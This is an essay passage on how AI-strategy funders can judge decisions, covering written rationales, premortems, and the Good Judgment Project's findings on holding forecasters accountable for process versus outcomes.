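Recording the reasons for a decision makes it harder for people to rewrite them once they know the result. Suppose a funder expects a grant to produce a test for deception that two AI companies will adopt by 2028, but the researchers instead publish a popular paper about a different subject. Staff might remember the grant as a success unless they can check the record and see that their explanation of how it would reduce risk was wrong. They still won't know what the researchers would have done without the money, and a vague record will let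 them claim success whatever happens.

Staff can find some weaknesses in a plan before they spend anything on it by holding a premortem, a method developed by Klein. The leader asks the team to imagine that the plan has failed disastrously. Each person writes down reasons for the failure, and the group discusses them. Because everyone has the same task, people who would hesitate to criticize a popular plan can do so without seeming disloyal.

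Premortems mainly help teams notice considerations they have missed. Laboratory experiments suggest that people give more specific explanations for an event when they treat it as certain than when they treat it as possible. That doesn't prove that premortems lead to better strategies. The team still has to decide which imagined failures are likely, usually with no more feedback than before, and may abandon a good plan because somebody told a vivid story. Holding a premortem for each option, including doing nothing, makes the comparison fairer.

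Organizations also choose whether to hold people accountable for results or for process. In laboratory experiments, people have generally judged better when they had to justify how they reached a decision than when they answered only for the outcome. People who answer for outcomes may become defensive or keep supporting a failing project in the hope of rescuing it.

The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability for ten months. Those held accountable for their accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for following good practices, and their lead grew over time. The second group was better at sharing knowledge that helped other people. Forecasters held accountable for both gained some of each benefit.

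Forecasters in a tournament regularly learn how events turned out, so they can discover useful habits that no official guideline mentions. Strategists rarely get this feedback. A funder could therefore hold strategists accountable for the accuracy of their predictions on questions with early answers, such as whether a grantee will finish a project, and for how they reason about long-run effects.

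Feedback on process also has to come from someone who can recognize good thinking. Klein and Baxter recommend process feedback because a student usually can't tell from a bad result what to do differently, but they expect an instructor to diagnose what is wrong with the student's thinking. AI strategy has no instructors whose own long-run decisions have proved right. A reviewer can notice contradictions, missing options and ignored evidence, but often won't be able to tell which of two careful strategists has the better plan.
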